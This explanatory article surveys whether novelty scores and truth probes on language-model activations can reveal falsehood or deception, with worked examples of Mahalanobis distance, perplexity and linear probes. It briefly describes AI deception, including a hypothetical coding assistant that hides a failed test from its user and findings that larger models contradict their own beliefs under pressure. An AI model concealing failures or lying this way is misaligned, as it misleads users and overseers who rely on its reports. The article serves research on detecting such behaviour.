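# Does distance from the training distribution reveal falsehood or deception in a language model's activations?

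## What is the difference between a novel input, a false statement and a lie?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a new list of numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) represents a layer's output for one input as a table with a row for each token and a column for each number in the list. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) fed sentences such as "Paris is in Italy" to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and kept only the last token's activation at a single layer, which was 4,096 numbers per sentence.

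Engineers don't assign meanings to a model's activations, but the activations carry information, which researchers look for in two ways. They can compute a distance score, which measures how far an activation lies from a collection of ordinary ones. Or they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations of statements labelled true from those of statements labelled false. The distance score is easier to use because it needs no labels, so it would be convenient if unusual activations were the ones that came from false or dishonest statements. It is hard to discuss whether they are without separating novelty, falsehood, the model's own belief, and deception.

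### Novel compared with what?

An input is novel only relative to a reference distribution, and researchers use at least four kinds. The broadest is the pretraining text, from which the model first learned to predict tokens. A narrower one is the fine-tuning data, which adapts the model to a task. For a truth probe, the reference is the set of labelled statements it was trained on. Someone who monitors a deployed model may instead collect responses they have already checked and trust, then measure how far each new response is from them.

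Whether a text is novel depends on the reference texts it is compared with. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares Yelp reviews of local businesses with a reference set of film reviews. A paragraph about slow waiters is novel relative to the film reviews, but the same paragraph is ordinary relative to other Yelp reviews.

Whether an input is novel to a probe also depends on the probe's own training set. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained probes on single statements and found that they worked well on short conversations ending on a false claim, but poorly on longer ones where the false claim came earlier. Small talk after a claim is ordinary input for a chat model, but it was novel to these probes because their training set held only bare statements.

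Pretraining text is the hardest reference to use, since outsiders often do not know what is in it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and out-of-distribution inputs as blurry for models trained on web-scale text. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that they expected to contain no typos. They could then add typos and be nearly certain that the model had never seen one. Even when the training set is known, there is no natural line between familiar and out-of-distribution inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened photographs step by step in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). Their image classifier got 94% right at the first level and still got about 80% right at the second, and they saw no principled point at which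 to declare the pictures out-of-distribution.

### Wrong, and lying

Whether a statement is false depends on the world and can be checked against a source such as a map or an archive, but whether a model believes it depends on the model. "Belief" is a loaded word for a neural network, so researchers use a behavioural stand-in. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's answer as its belief if the model gives it without pressure to say otherwise and answers consistently when asked again. If the answers conflict, they record no belief.

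A model may also represent a statement as neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may not represent it that way. Their datasets also include statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they label neither true nor false. A probe with only two outputs has to classify such statements as one or the other.

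Beliefs in this sense also change with the context. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and then found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They think the instruction changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

A model lies when it makes a statement that it internally represents as false. Ren and colleagues also require that the speaker intend the listener to accept the statement. Deception is any behaviour meant to cause a false belief, whether or not it involves a false statement. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) includes deliberate concealment in its definition. For example, a coding assistant deceives the user if it reports the nine tests its program passed and omits the one it failed so that the user will think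 nothing is wrong. A model can also write false sentences without trying to deceive anyone, as when it voices a swindler in a short story.

Papers define lying differently. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens explicitly use "lie" for any falsehood, intended or not, whereas the labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude ordinary factual and reasoning errors from deception. A result about "lie detection" can therefore concern inaccuracy rather than deception. Accuracy and honesty can also move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orderings), while honesty fell (−0.60), meaning that models trained with more computation tended to contradict their own beliefs more often under pressure.

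### Four statements

Crossing truth with familiarity gives four cells. The reference in this grid is the pretraining text of a model trained before November 2026.

| | Familiar | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Paris is the capital of France." | "The Riemann hypothesis has been proved." |
| **False** | "The Riemann hypothesis is unproved." | "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador." |

The Dharān sentence, one of the false statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad collected, places a little-discussed city in the wrong country. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and for more than a century and a half every accurate account described it as open. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean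 and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four separate machine checks, all without errors.

Now put both Riemann sentences to a model whose training ended earlier. Everything it read supports "unproved". If it repeats that, it is wrong, but it is not lying, because the statement matches its belief. Smith and colleagues make the same point about training cutoffs in general: they would not expect a detector to catch an error of this kind, since the model is simply mistaken. Oddly, the same model could lie by saying something true. Suppose a user presses it to announce that the hypothesis has been proved, and it complies while still representing the claim as false. By the definition above that is a lie, though it happens to be correct. (If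 the user instead shows it the news, its belief may change, and then it is not lying either. Ren and colleagues kept prompts offering new evidence out of their test for this reason.)

The example also shows a limit on what activations can reveal. Given the same surrounding text, a model with fixed weights computes the same activation for "The Riemann hypothesis is unproved" in December 2026 as it did in December 2025, even though the sentence was true in December 2025 and is now false. A distance score or probe that uses only the activation can't detect that change. At best, it can recover what the model represents as true.

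A sentence can describe a novel event in familiar wording. The words of "The Riemann hypothesis has been proved" are all common, and the sentence may well have appeared in the training text, in old false announcements or hypothetical passages, even though that text could not contain a report of a real proof. A novelty score that responds mainly to wording could easily be low for this sentence, while a true sentence in an odd format might score very high.

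### Why the properties run together

Models make more mistakes about rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why using birthdays, which a model has to memorize because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text occur exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, because the share of facts seen once estimates how much the model has never seen. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), also reports that performance falls non-linearly as knowledge gets rarer.

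Rarity also raises at least one common distance score, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. *TailNLG* (2026) finds higher perplexity for obscure subjects, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, than for well-documented ones, such as London. Because unfamiliar subjects also make errors more likely, the score can appear to detect errors when it is responding to unfamiliarity.

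The strength of the link depends on the model. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models for all the information they had about 600 Wikipedia subjects, in three bands of popularity, and checked the resulting statements against reference documents. For DeepSeek V3.2, the documents supported 51% of statements about the least popular subjects and 63% about the most popular. The figures were 76% and 79% for GPT-5.4, and 51% and 54% for Llama 4 Scout. The prompt left the choice of facts to the models and told them to return an empty list for unfamiliar subjects. This probably hides some of the effect of rarity, because omitted facts can't count as errors. GPT-5.4 did cover less of the reference material on unpopular subjects, 24% compared with 39% for popular ones.

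Some errors have nothing to do with rarity. Kalai and colleagues list out-of-distribution prompts as one cause of error and, separately, falsehoods copied from the training text. A popular misconception appears many times in that text. Guérin and colleagues describe the same two mismatches in image classifiers, which can be right on inputs far from the training data and wrong on inputs close to it. A monitor that rejects whatever is novel therefore raises false alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly and misses errors on familiar ones.

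Lying might produce unusual activations because it may take extra effort. People under interrogation are often more stressed when they lie, and a model that has the true answer but gives a false one might likewise have to do more work. *Rift* (2026) reports a result consistent with this idea. A quantity computed from the activations, which the paper calls residual rank, was higher for every lie a model invented than for the matching truthful answer, and it rose again when the researchers told the model to conceal the lie. They warn that the instruction to conceal also made the prompt longer, and that length alone can raise residual rank. Smith and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether lying has any consistent internal mechanism, and they note that even people can lie without stress.

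### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases a detector catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

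A distance score might give the four statements in the grid these invented values: Riemann unproved 1, Paris 2, Riemann proved 6, Dharān 8. Both novel statements score higher than both familiar ones, so the score ranks all four pairs correctly and detects novelty perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The same score detects falsehood no better than chance. The false Dharān statement scores higher than both true statements, but the false "unproved" statement scores higher than neither, so it ranks only two of the four pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.5.

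Real data that perplexity easily detects as novel may or may not reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that perplexity separated Yelp reviews from SST-2, a set of film reviews, with an AUROC of 0.987. Yet a classifier trained on SST-2 to tell praise from complaint was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. When the reference set was instead film reviews from IMDB, the AUROC for detecting Yelp reviews was only 0.779. In another test, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity detected a shift between datasets with an AUROC of 0.946, and that shift cut accuracy from 90.1% to 67.5%.

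A novel input can produce an ordinary activation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so the dogs' activations fell among the cats'. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean relative to the spread of the data, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

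So an unusual input may not produce an unusual activation, and an unusual activation may not mean that a statement is false or dishonest. To reveal falsehood or deception, a distance score computed without true or false labels would have to rank falsehoods above truths, or lies above honest answers, more often than chance, even when the falsehood is familiar and the truth is new.

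## How is distance from the training distribution measured?

A novelty detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. Ideally, the score would track the input's probability under the reference distribution. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as out-of-distribution if that probability falls below a small cutoff. Nobody knows the probability of a real text, so in practice a score only has to put inputs in roughly the right order. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the percentage of novel inputs that also pass, which would be 95% if the scores were random.

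Some scores use the model's output probabilities for possible answers, or the raw numbers used to calculate those probabilities. Others use the activations and need a reference set to compare them with.

### Scores computed from outputs

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, as a sign of how familiar an input is. If no class stands out, this probability is low and the input is probably novel. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution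 detection" and made detectors easier to evaluate by repurposing existing datasets.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the score from the beginning both to find inputs that the classifier got wrong and to find inputs from a different dataset. They also reported the average probability that classifiers gave to their wrong answers, to show that the score is misleading when read directly as confidence.

Softmax discards some information. If every logit falls by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. The energy score keeps the overall level. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) gives it as

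E = −T · log(e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits and T is a constant that the engineer sets. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy. Take a classifier with two classes and T = 1. Logits of 8 and 0 give a maximum softmax probability of 0.9997, and so do logits of 2 and −6, because the gap is 8 both times. The energies are about −8 and −2, so only the energy score ranks the second input as more novel.

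In a language model the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and both of these scores describe a single prediction, that of the next token. Perplexity covers a whole text:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, p₂ is the probability it assigned to the second given the first, and so on through all N tokens. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the tokens of a two-token text, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had assigned 1/4 to each.

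Perplexity needs no reference set, because the model's predictions already reflect its training data. It is only a proxy for novelty, since randomness and repetition also affect how predictable a text is. A page of winning lottery numbers has high perplexity no matter how many such pages the model has read. A nonsense phrase repeated two hundred times soon becomes easy to predict, even if no training text contained it.

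### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats every direction in activation space alike. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, so a gap of 3 might be routine in one direction and almost unheard of in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this in four steps:

1. Run the model on N reference inputs and keep one activation, h, for each.
2. Average these activations to get the mean, μ.
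3. Compute the covariance matrix, C, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction. It is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the reference set.
4. For a new activation h, compute d² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ).

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) makes the formula easier to follow by splitting it into one term per direction. The directions are perpendicular, and the reference data are uncorrelated along them. In each direction, the new activation's offset from the mean is squared and divided by the variance of the reference data. The sum of these terms is d².

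Suppose activations had only two entries, with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 9 and 1, and no correlation. The point (6, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36/9 = 4, while the point (0, 3) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/1 = 9. The first point is twice as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is only two standard deviations away, while the second is three standard deviations away.

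Estimating the covariance matrix C takes a lot of data. Each Llama-3-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, so C has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it can't be inverted unless the reference set holds more than 4,096 activations. With a smaller set, engineers have to compress the activations or adjust C before inverting it.

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed Mahalanobis distance as a novelty detector for neural networks in 2018. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), Lee's team fitted a separate mean for each class of a classifier but a single covariance matrix for all classes, and scored an input by its distance from the nearest class mean. This implicitly assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape.

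The method worked well when the novel inputs looked nothing like the familiar ones, but less well when the differences were subtler. Ren, Fort and colleagues found why by testing a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, on photos from the ten other classes of CIFAR-10. Familiar and novel photos differed in the 120 directions of greatest variance. In the remaining directions they were about equally far from the mean, but those directions still added to the total distance and obscured the difference.

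Their fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance, which measures how far the activation lies from a broader background set:

relative d² = d²(from the reference set) − d²(from the background set)

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the background data have the same mean as the reference data but variances of 9 and 16. The point (6, 0) then has a background distance of 4 and a relative score of 0, because the reference and background data have the same variance in that direction. The score of the point (0, 3) falls only slightly, from 9 to 9 − 9/16, or about 8.4. On the CIFAR photos, where the background was the whole training set without its class labels, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

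The correction also helped with text. CLINC is a collection of user requests, and the detector must find those outside the known categories. With activations from the language model BERT, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the known categories, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.979 and the correction no longer helped. They suspect that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions.

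A distance score can get worse as the model improves. In a test on genetic sequences, Ren, Fort and colleagues found that a classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% late in training, while the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531.

### From classifiers to language models

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied distance scores to models that write summaries and translations. They used the scores to detect novel inputs and to withhold outputs that were likely to be poor. Summarization and translation models have no classes, so the method needs only one mean. It also needs a single activation for each text, so they averaged the activations of all the text's tokens.

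Averaging activations over a text's tokens can hide the text's novelty, as an example from Hofmann and colleagues shows. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with activations near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while every novel text has two tokens with activations near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No token in a novel text has an activation close to that of any familiar token, yet both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance of the averages cannot distinguish them.

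The reference set is also hard to choose for a general-purpose language model. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that even when engineers can obtain the pretraining text, the model may perform badly on parts of it. They fit the distance to tokens from answers already marked correct, so their method uses truth labels. For the background, they suggest a broad collection of web text such as C4.

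Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that the reference activations form a single cloud. Suppose they form two tight clusters, around (0, 5) and (10, 5). The mean is (5, 5), where there are no data, yet a new activation there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. Its nearest reference activation is about 5 away, so a nearest-neighbour score correctly marks it as unusual. However, the detector has to store the reference set and search it for every new input. Many versions use the distance to the k-th closest activation, so that one stray reference point does not give a novel input a low distance.

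| Score | Computed from | Needs | What signals novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Outputs | Nothing further | No single answer stands out |
| Energy | Outputs | Logits | The logits are low overall |
| Perplexity | Outputs | A probability for each token of the text | The text was hard to predict |
| Mahalanobis | Activations | Mean and covariance of a reference set | The activation is far from the mean, given the usual spread |
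| Relative Mahalanobis | Activations | The same, plus a background set | The activation fits the reference set worse than the background |
| Nearest neighbour | Activations | The stored reference set | No reference activation is close |

### How well the scores detect novelty

None of the conditions in the last column is quite the same as being novel. Hofmann and colleagues compared several of the scores on PEGASUS, a model that had learned to summarise BBC news articles. The novel inputs were news from other publishers (the CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom collections), Reddit posts, and the chat conversations of a dataset called SAMSum. These are the AUROCs:

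| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, activations for the input | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbour, activations for the input | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis, activations for the summary | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Nearest neighbour, activations for the summary | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

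The activation scores easily separated chats and forum posts from news, but they were much worse at separating one publisher's news from another's. Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN/Daily Mail, because the model's summaries of those unfamiliar articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of familiar ones. Ren, Luo and colleagues had noticed that a model trained on BBC articles often wrote only "All images are copyrighted" when given a CNN article. A stock sentence like that may well have low perplexity, which could explain the result.

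Some of the trouble came from averaging over tokens, which obscured a difference that was present in the activations. AP-OOD, the method Hofmann and colleagues propose, instead learns how much weight to give each token, and it reached 0.97 on the CNN/Daily Mail inputs.

Li and colleagues argue that in other cases the activations contain no difference to detect. They took activations from four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They then trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both the familiar and the novel images, which no real detector has. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two on the harder datasets. They count its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no activation-based score can remove. That is slightly too strong, because a detector with a curved boundary might remove some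 of that error. Still, the overlap can be severe, as it was for their dog images whose activations fell among those of cats.

Uninformative directions also lower accuracy. Li and colleagues reduced the activations to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and kept whichever number gave the best result. This improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on average. But they had to look at the novel images to choose the number, and the choice did not transfer. On a vision transformer, components that improved detection of one set of novel images worsened detection of textures and wildlife photos. Relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to discount uninformative directions without using any novel data, but on vision transformers it improved detection very little or even made it worse.

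Output scores also fail, because a model can be unsure which answer is right even when the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so more than one label fits. The classifiers were so uncertain about these familiar photos that output scores separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the classifiers were confident about pictures of stripes, which belonged to none of their classes. Li and colleagues found the same problem in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs based on image captions, a source BART had not trained on, the maximum softmax probability failed to flag 95.6%, about the same as guessing.

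Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which can discard any information that doesn't help them tell their classes apart. A language model has to predict every kind of token, so it probably preserves more distinctions. Broader training helped in the image tests, but even with a very large vision model trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on the hardest dataset stayed above 5%.

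### When novel inputs land near the centre

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that novel inputs often produce smaller activations, although the word "distance" suggests that they end up far from everything familiar. They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on inputs that differed more and more from the training data. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs drifted toward a constant, usually close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

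Kang and colleagues propose that a network's output approaches a constant on novel inputs because their activations shrink through the layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming activation by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, called a bias. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a small set of directions, the ones that activations from training inputs tend to lie along. A novel input's activation lies partly outside those directions, so the product is smaller, and this shrinkage accumulates over many layers until the biases largely determine the output. To test this, Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photos, and found that activations in the later layers shrank as the distortion grew. They also calculated what a network would output if the activation at a late layer were exactly zero, and the result was close to the constant they had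 seen in the experiments.

Novel inputs do not always produce smaller activations, and the same researchers report some of the exceptions. Images altered to fool a classifier produced larger activations than ordinary images. Face photos with speckled noise also produced larger activations in a network that estimates age. The network gave higher age estimates for these photos, and the researchers suspect that it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. Müller and Hein also conclude that smaller activations are not a general rule for novel inputs.

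For text, Kang and colleagues measured only outputs, so the evidence of shrinking activations comes from image networks. A later study of language models, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), also found a drift in outputs. When fine-tuned models were asked unfamiliar questions, they defaulted to the kind of response that their fine-tuning data had paired with unfamiliar questions, and changing only those examples changed the default. An unfamiliar question can therefore get an answer that looks routine.

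A distance score can make a novel input look familiar if its activation is small. Suppose activations form a Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction. Chance variations across so many dimensions nearly cancel out, so almost every point lies close to √4096 = 64 units from the centre. Practically no points fall near the centre itself, even though the density is highest there. Li and colleagues use this geometry to distinguish typicality from density. A novel input whose activation shrank to zero would have a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and would therefore be rated as familiar as possible.

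Müller and Hein found a related failure in several real image models, where small activations received small Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was familiar. Plain black or single-colour pictures, which should be easy to reject, were often accepted as familiar because they produced small activations. The lengths of activations for familiar images also varied far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Müller and Hein therefore rescale every activation to length 1 before fitting the mean and covariance, so that only its direction affects the distance.

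For one model, this cut the share of novel images accepted as familiar from 58.2% to 31.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Averaged over 44 models and five datasets, the share fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. It was 48.9% for nearest-neighbour distance, 52.7% for maximum softmax probability and 53.0% for energy.

### Learning the shape of the data

Researchers can train a second network to learn how a language model's activations are distributed, instead of assuming they form a Gaussian cloud. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. They collected one billion activations from a middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text, mixed each with random noise, and trained the second network to predict the difference between the noise and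 the original activation. The trained network can generate new activations from pure noise.

To check the result, Luo and colleagues compared generated and real activations by Fréchet distance, which is zero when two sets of activations have the same mean and covariance. For the smaller of their two Llama models, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for activations generated by the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, an established tool that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned features. Two samples of real activations differed by 0.22. Luo and colleagues suggest that a large prediction error from their diffusion model might flag out-of-distribution activations, but they leave testing this to future work.

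The layer at which distance is measured might matter less than one would expect. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) followed tokens through the layers of two language models and estimated each token's local density, or how crowded its neighbourhood was. Tokens largely kept their local density from layer to layer and did not tend to move toward denser regions. If other models behave the same way, a token that is isolated at one layer will usually be isolated at the next.

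A more accurate density model may be a worse novelty detector, because detection also depends on what the novel inputs look like. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values drawn from a Gaussian centred on 0 and novel values from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The correct density model for the familiar values is centred on 0, and distance from 0 detects the novel values with an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar values badly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92. The shifted model detects novelty better because it ranks larger values as more novel, so it doesn't wrongly flag familiar values far below 0, as the correct model does.

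The same thing happened with the activations of an ImageNet classifier. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that treats every direction alike, the model described familiar images worse but detected novel ones better. Euclidean distance beat Mahalanobis distance on that test. They also tried scoring images by the prediction error of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photos, the same kind of score that Luo and colleagues propose for activations. It worked reasonably well on wildlife photos but failed badly on textures, which the diffusion model could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

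## How are truth and lie signals read from activations?

A distance score uses one reference collection, while researchers train a truth probe on two, one of statements labeled true and one of statements labeled false. They can then use the probe on unlabeled statements.

### Building a probe

Most truth probes are linear. They multiply each entry of an activation by a weight, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. Building one requires choosing the labelled statements, the layer and token to take activations from, and a way to set the weights.

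In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to write one true and one false statement for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that an ending like "China" would not itself suggest a falsehood.

Marks and Tegmark chose the layer and token by looking for activations that affect the model's answer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and recorded how far the prediction moved from FALSE toward TRUE. Swaps had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt. They used the activation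 over the statement's full stop, at layer 15. Activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

The simplest way to set the weights is to subtract one class mean from the other:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the mean of the false ones. The vector θ is an estimate of the truth direction. For a new activation x, measured from the overall mean, the probe gives

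p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵀx))

so a positive value of θᵀx means "true" and a negative value means "false".

Logistic regression uses the same kind of formula, with weights w and a constant b in place of θ, but it finds them by repeatedly adjusting their values to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The resulting weights separate the classes well but may not point along the direction in which the model represents truth. If another property, such as the topic, partly overlaps with that direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid the interference.

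Subtracting means can also be corrected for interference, by dividing out the spread of the activations within each class:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵀC⁻¹x))

C is a covariance matrix, as in Mahalanobis distance, but it measures spread around each class's own mean. Suppose activations have two entries, true statements average (3, 1), false ones average (−3, −1), and the variances within each class are 9 and 1. Then θ is (6, 2), and the corrected weights are (6/9, 2/1), or about (0.67, 2). The point (−2, 1) scores −10 with the plain weights, which classifies it as false, but about 0.67 with the corrected weights, which classifies it as true. The corrected classification is more plausible because the point's squared Mahalanobis distance is about 2.8 from the true mean and 4.1 from the false mean.

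The corrected score is half the difference between those two squared distances. So this probe uses the same measurements as a Mahalanobis novelty detector, but uses them to determine which of two labelled groups is closer. Marks and Tegmark used the correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, since a different dataset may have a different spread.

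### What the training pairs teach

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its two training classes, which may not be what the researcher meant to measure. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested two directions on multiple-choice science questions. They computed the first by comparing questions followed by the correct answer with questions followed by no answer, and the second by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones. On the small model Gemma-2-2B, the answer that scored highest along the first direction was correct 27.6% of the time, little better than guessing among four options. The answer that scored highest along the second was correct 66.5% of the time.

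The first direction was more consistent across questions than the second. It captured the change that occurs when any answer follows a question. A large and reliable shift in activations can therefore be unrelated to correctness.

Early truth probes had a subtler version of this problem. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these probes failed on statements containing "not". To see how that can happen, suppose an activation has one entry for truth and another for association, meaning how closely the things named in the statement go together.

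| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy. | 1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | 2 |

Training on the first two statements gives θ = (2, 4). The probe then scores "Paris is not in Italy" at 2 − 8 = −6 and "Paris is not in France" at −2 + 8 = 6, so it gets both wrong. Training on all four gives θ = (2, 0), because the association entries cancel, and the probe gets all four right.

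Marks and Tegmark observed a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false city statements was roughly opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and finally aligned. The example shows the same progression if the association entry shrinks from 2 to 1 and then below 1. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents something like close association and only later a more abstract notion of truth. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negation with two directions, one that separates true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences, and one along which true and false swap sides when the sentence is negated.

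In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of a statement and its negation, exactly one of which is true, and looks for a direction along which the two are far apart. The method alone does not determine which end of the direction means "true". It also had trouble generalizing, and it could pick out any other property that differs within the pairs instead of truth.

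All of these methods vary the statement. To look for dishonesty instead, researchers can keep the sentence fixed and instruct the model to be honest in one run and dishonest in the other. The topic, wording and truth of the sentence are then identical in both classes, so the probe can only learn what the instruction changed. In principle, such a probe could detect a lie that happens to be true, which a probe for factual truth could not, like the announcement of the Riemann proof by a model that represents it as false.

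An instruction to be dishonest changes several things. The activations may reflect the word "dishonest" or the fact that the model is playing a role. The same true sentence is also less predictable after an instruction to lie than after an instruction to be honest. And a model that writes falsehoods at a user's request is not deceiving that user.

### Truth or probable text?

Language models usually assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations such as "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'". A probe trained on these statements could therefore do very well by detecting how surprising the text was, which perplexity already measures.

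Researchers can use negated statements to distinguish truth from probability. LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", although "France" makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations, so a probe that responded only to probability would do worse than chance on both sets.

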